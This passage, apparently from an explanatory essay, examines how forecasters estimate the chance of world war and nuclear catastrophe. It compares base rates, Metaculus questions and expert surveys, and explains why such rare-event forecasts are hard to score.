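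A more useful check, raised later in the same exchange, is to ask how likely a catastrophe of one size is to lead to a larger one, which most people can argue about more sensibly than a probability of one in 16 trillion. For the power law's answer to be right, a war that killed a tenth of humanity within a year would need at least a 15% chance of going on to kill everyone. Grilo thought this was far too high. Clare thought it high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and acknowledged that his estimate might be ten times too large.

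Clare's main reply was that past wars may be the wrong evidence. An estimate of one war of extinction every 16 trillion years is hard to reconcile with today's nuclear arsenals and continuing research on biological weapons. Greenblatt compared the method to forecasting asteroid strikes from asteroid deaths over the last 200 years, which would make a strike that killed a billion people seem almost impossible. Grilo answered that recorded wars have come much closer to causing extinction than recorded asteroid strikes have, and that the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962.

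That fall doesn't make the method reliable, because the data include no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. A forecaster should estimate the danger from such weapons separately and add it to the figure for conventional war. Five experienced forecasters from the group Samotsvety reviewed Clare's numbers and put the chance of a war causing human extinction this century at about 0.1%, a tenth of his estimate.

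### What forecasters expect now

In September 2026, *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22% on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities. About 3,300 people had made forecasts, and the figure was down from 25% three months earlier. Mantic's *When will World War Three start?* reproduces the question's rules, which require at least 10 million deaths, including civilians, and set conditions on which countries take part. The two World Wars are probably the only wars since 1823 that would qualify, so the earlier base rates are a fair comparison. The whole record gives a 24% chance of such a war before 2050, and the record since 1945 gives 12%. The Metaculus forecast is close to the 24% estimate, which assumes that the rate has not changed.

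Experts on international affairs sound much gloomier. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 of them for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. More than 40% expected a world war, meaning a war on several fronts among great powers, within ten years. The figure was 40% in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025).

The 40% is the share of experts who think a war more likely than not, though newspapers may read it as the probability of a war. That share would jump from 0% to 100% if every expert's estimate rose from 45% to 55%. The definition also has no minimum death toll, so a limited clash over Taiwan that spread to a second front might count.

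The same survey's answers on nuclear weapons give little reason to rely on it. In one year, the share of respondents who expected no nuclear use in the coming decade rose from 52% to 78%, far more than the sampling error of about four points either way. Aylward and colleagues suggest that particular countries now seem less likely to use the weapons. That may be true, but the danger over a whole decade seems unlikely to have halved in a year when the number of wars between states doubled.

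Harvard's Belfer Center describes a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave 1%. No such catastrophe has happened since 1945, so the gamma formula with the neutral prior gives 10%. It would give 5% with a prior shape of about a quarter, and 1% with about a twentieth. So the two groups differ over how likely such a catastrophe seemed before the 81 quiet years began, which we can't learn from the record.

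It helps to put the forecasts on one scale, by assuming a constant rate over each period:

| Event | Forecast | Implied chance per decade |
|---|---|---|
| World war before 2050 | 22% | 10% |
| War between the United States and Russia before 2050 | 10% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapon used as an act of war by 2050 | 20% | 9% |
| At least one offensive nuclear detonation by 2050 | 54% | 27% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045, experts | 5% | 2% |
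| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045, superforecasters | 1% | 0.5% |

The American–Russian figure is the October 2025 value from *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?*, a question Stevens posted in 2021.

The two rows on nuclear use describe nearly the same event on the same platform. Metaculus' *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* had 445 forecasters and stood at 20% in late 2024. On Metaculus' *How many nuclear weapons will be detonated offensively by 2050?* (2021), 148 forecasters put 46% on none in August 2025, which implies a 54% chance of at least one. Terrorism might count in one question and not the other, and the figures are eight months apart, but these differences can't explain most of the gap. It more likely arises because few people revisit a question that won't close for decades, and because asking for a number of weapons draws attention away from zero.

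### Why nobody can score these forecasts

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days should see rain on about seventy of them. World wars are too rare to check forecasts this way. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a world war at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. After ten quiet years, the record is only 1.1 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one. It would take about 330 quiet years for the record to be twenty times as likely.

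A war next year would be strong evidence for the higher forecast, because it would be ten times as likely under that forecast as under the lower one. But it would be a single case, and it would come too late to be useful. Scoring long-range forecasts takes a long time even when the events are less extreme. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed in 2022 and 2023 forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997.

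A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition is never met. The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in the autumn of 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson. The estimate seems to have prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using them. The Russians withdrew across the Dnipro that November without being encircled, so the estimate could not be tested.

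Forecasters can instead be tested on smaller events that happen more often or sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 participants answered questions about nuclear catastrophe alongside questions with earlier deadlines, such as whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or by 2030. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated* (2025) counts any nuclear explosion, including tests, and will have an answer within weeks.

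Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* describes forecasters who break a conflict down into the events that would come before it. During the clashes between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran, they produced forecasts within 12 hours. For its 2026 conflict risk assessment, the Council on Foreign Relations asks experts to rate thirty specific dangers, and it repeats the exercise each year. If the experts gave their ratings as probabilities with clear definitions, thirty a year would soon be enough to show who was well calibrated.

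These checks work well for how often wars begin. At the CoW rate of 0.52 a year, a forecaster expects about five new wars between states in a decade. If that rate is right, only about 7% of decades would have fewer than two or more than nine, so a forecaster can notice a badly wrong rate fairly soon.

Trend tests are poor at detecting changes in how likely wars are to grow. Suppose the chance that a war of more than 10,000 battle deaths goes on to pass 100,000 has fallen from Clauset's 30% to 15%. A test would need about 50 such wars to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Only two or three begin each decade, so collecting 50 would take about two centuries.
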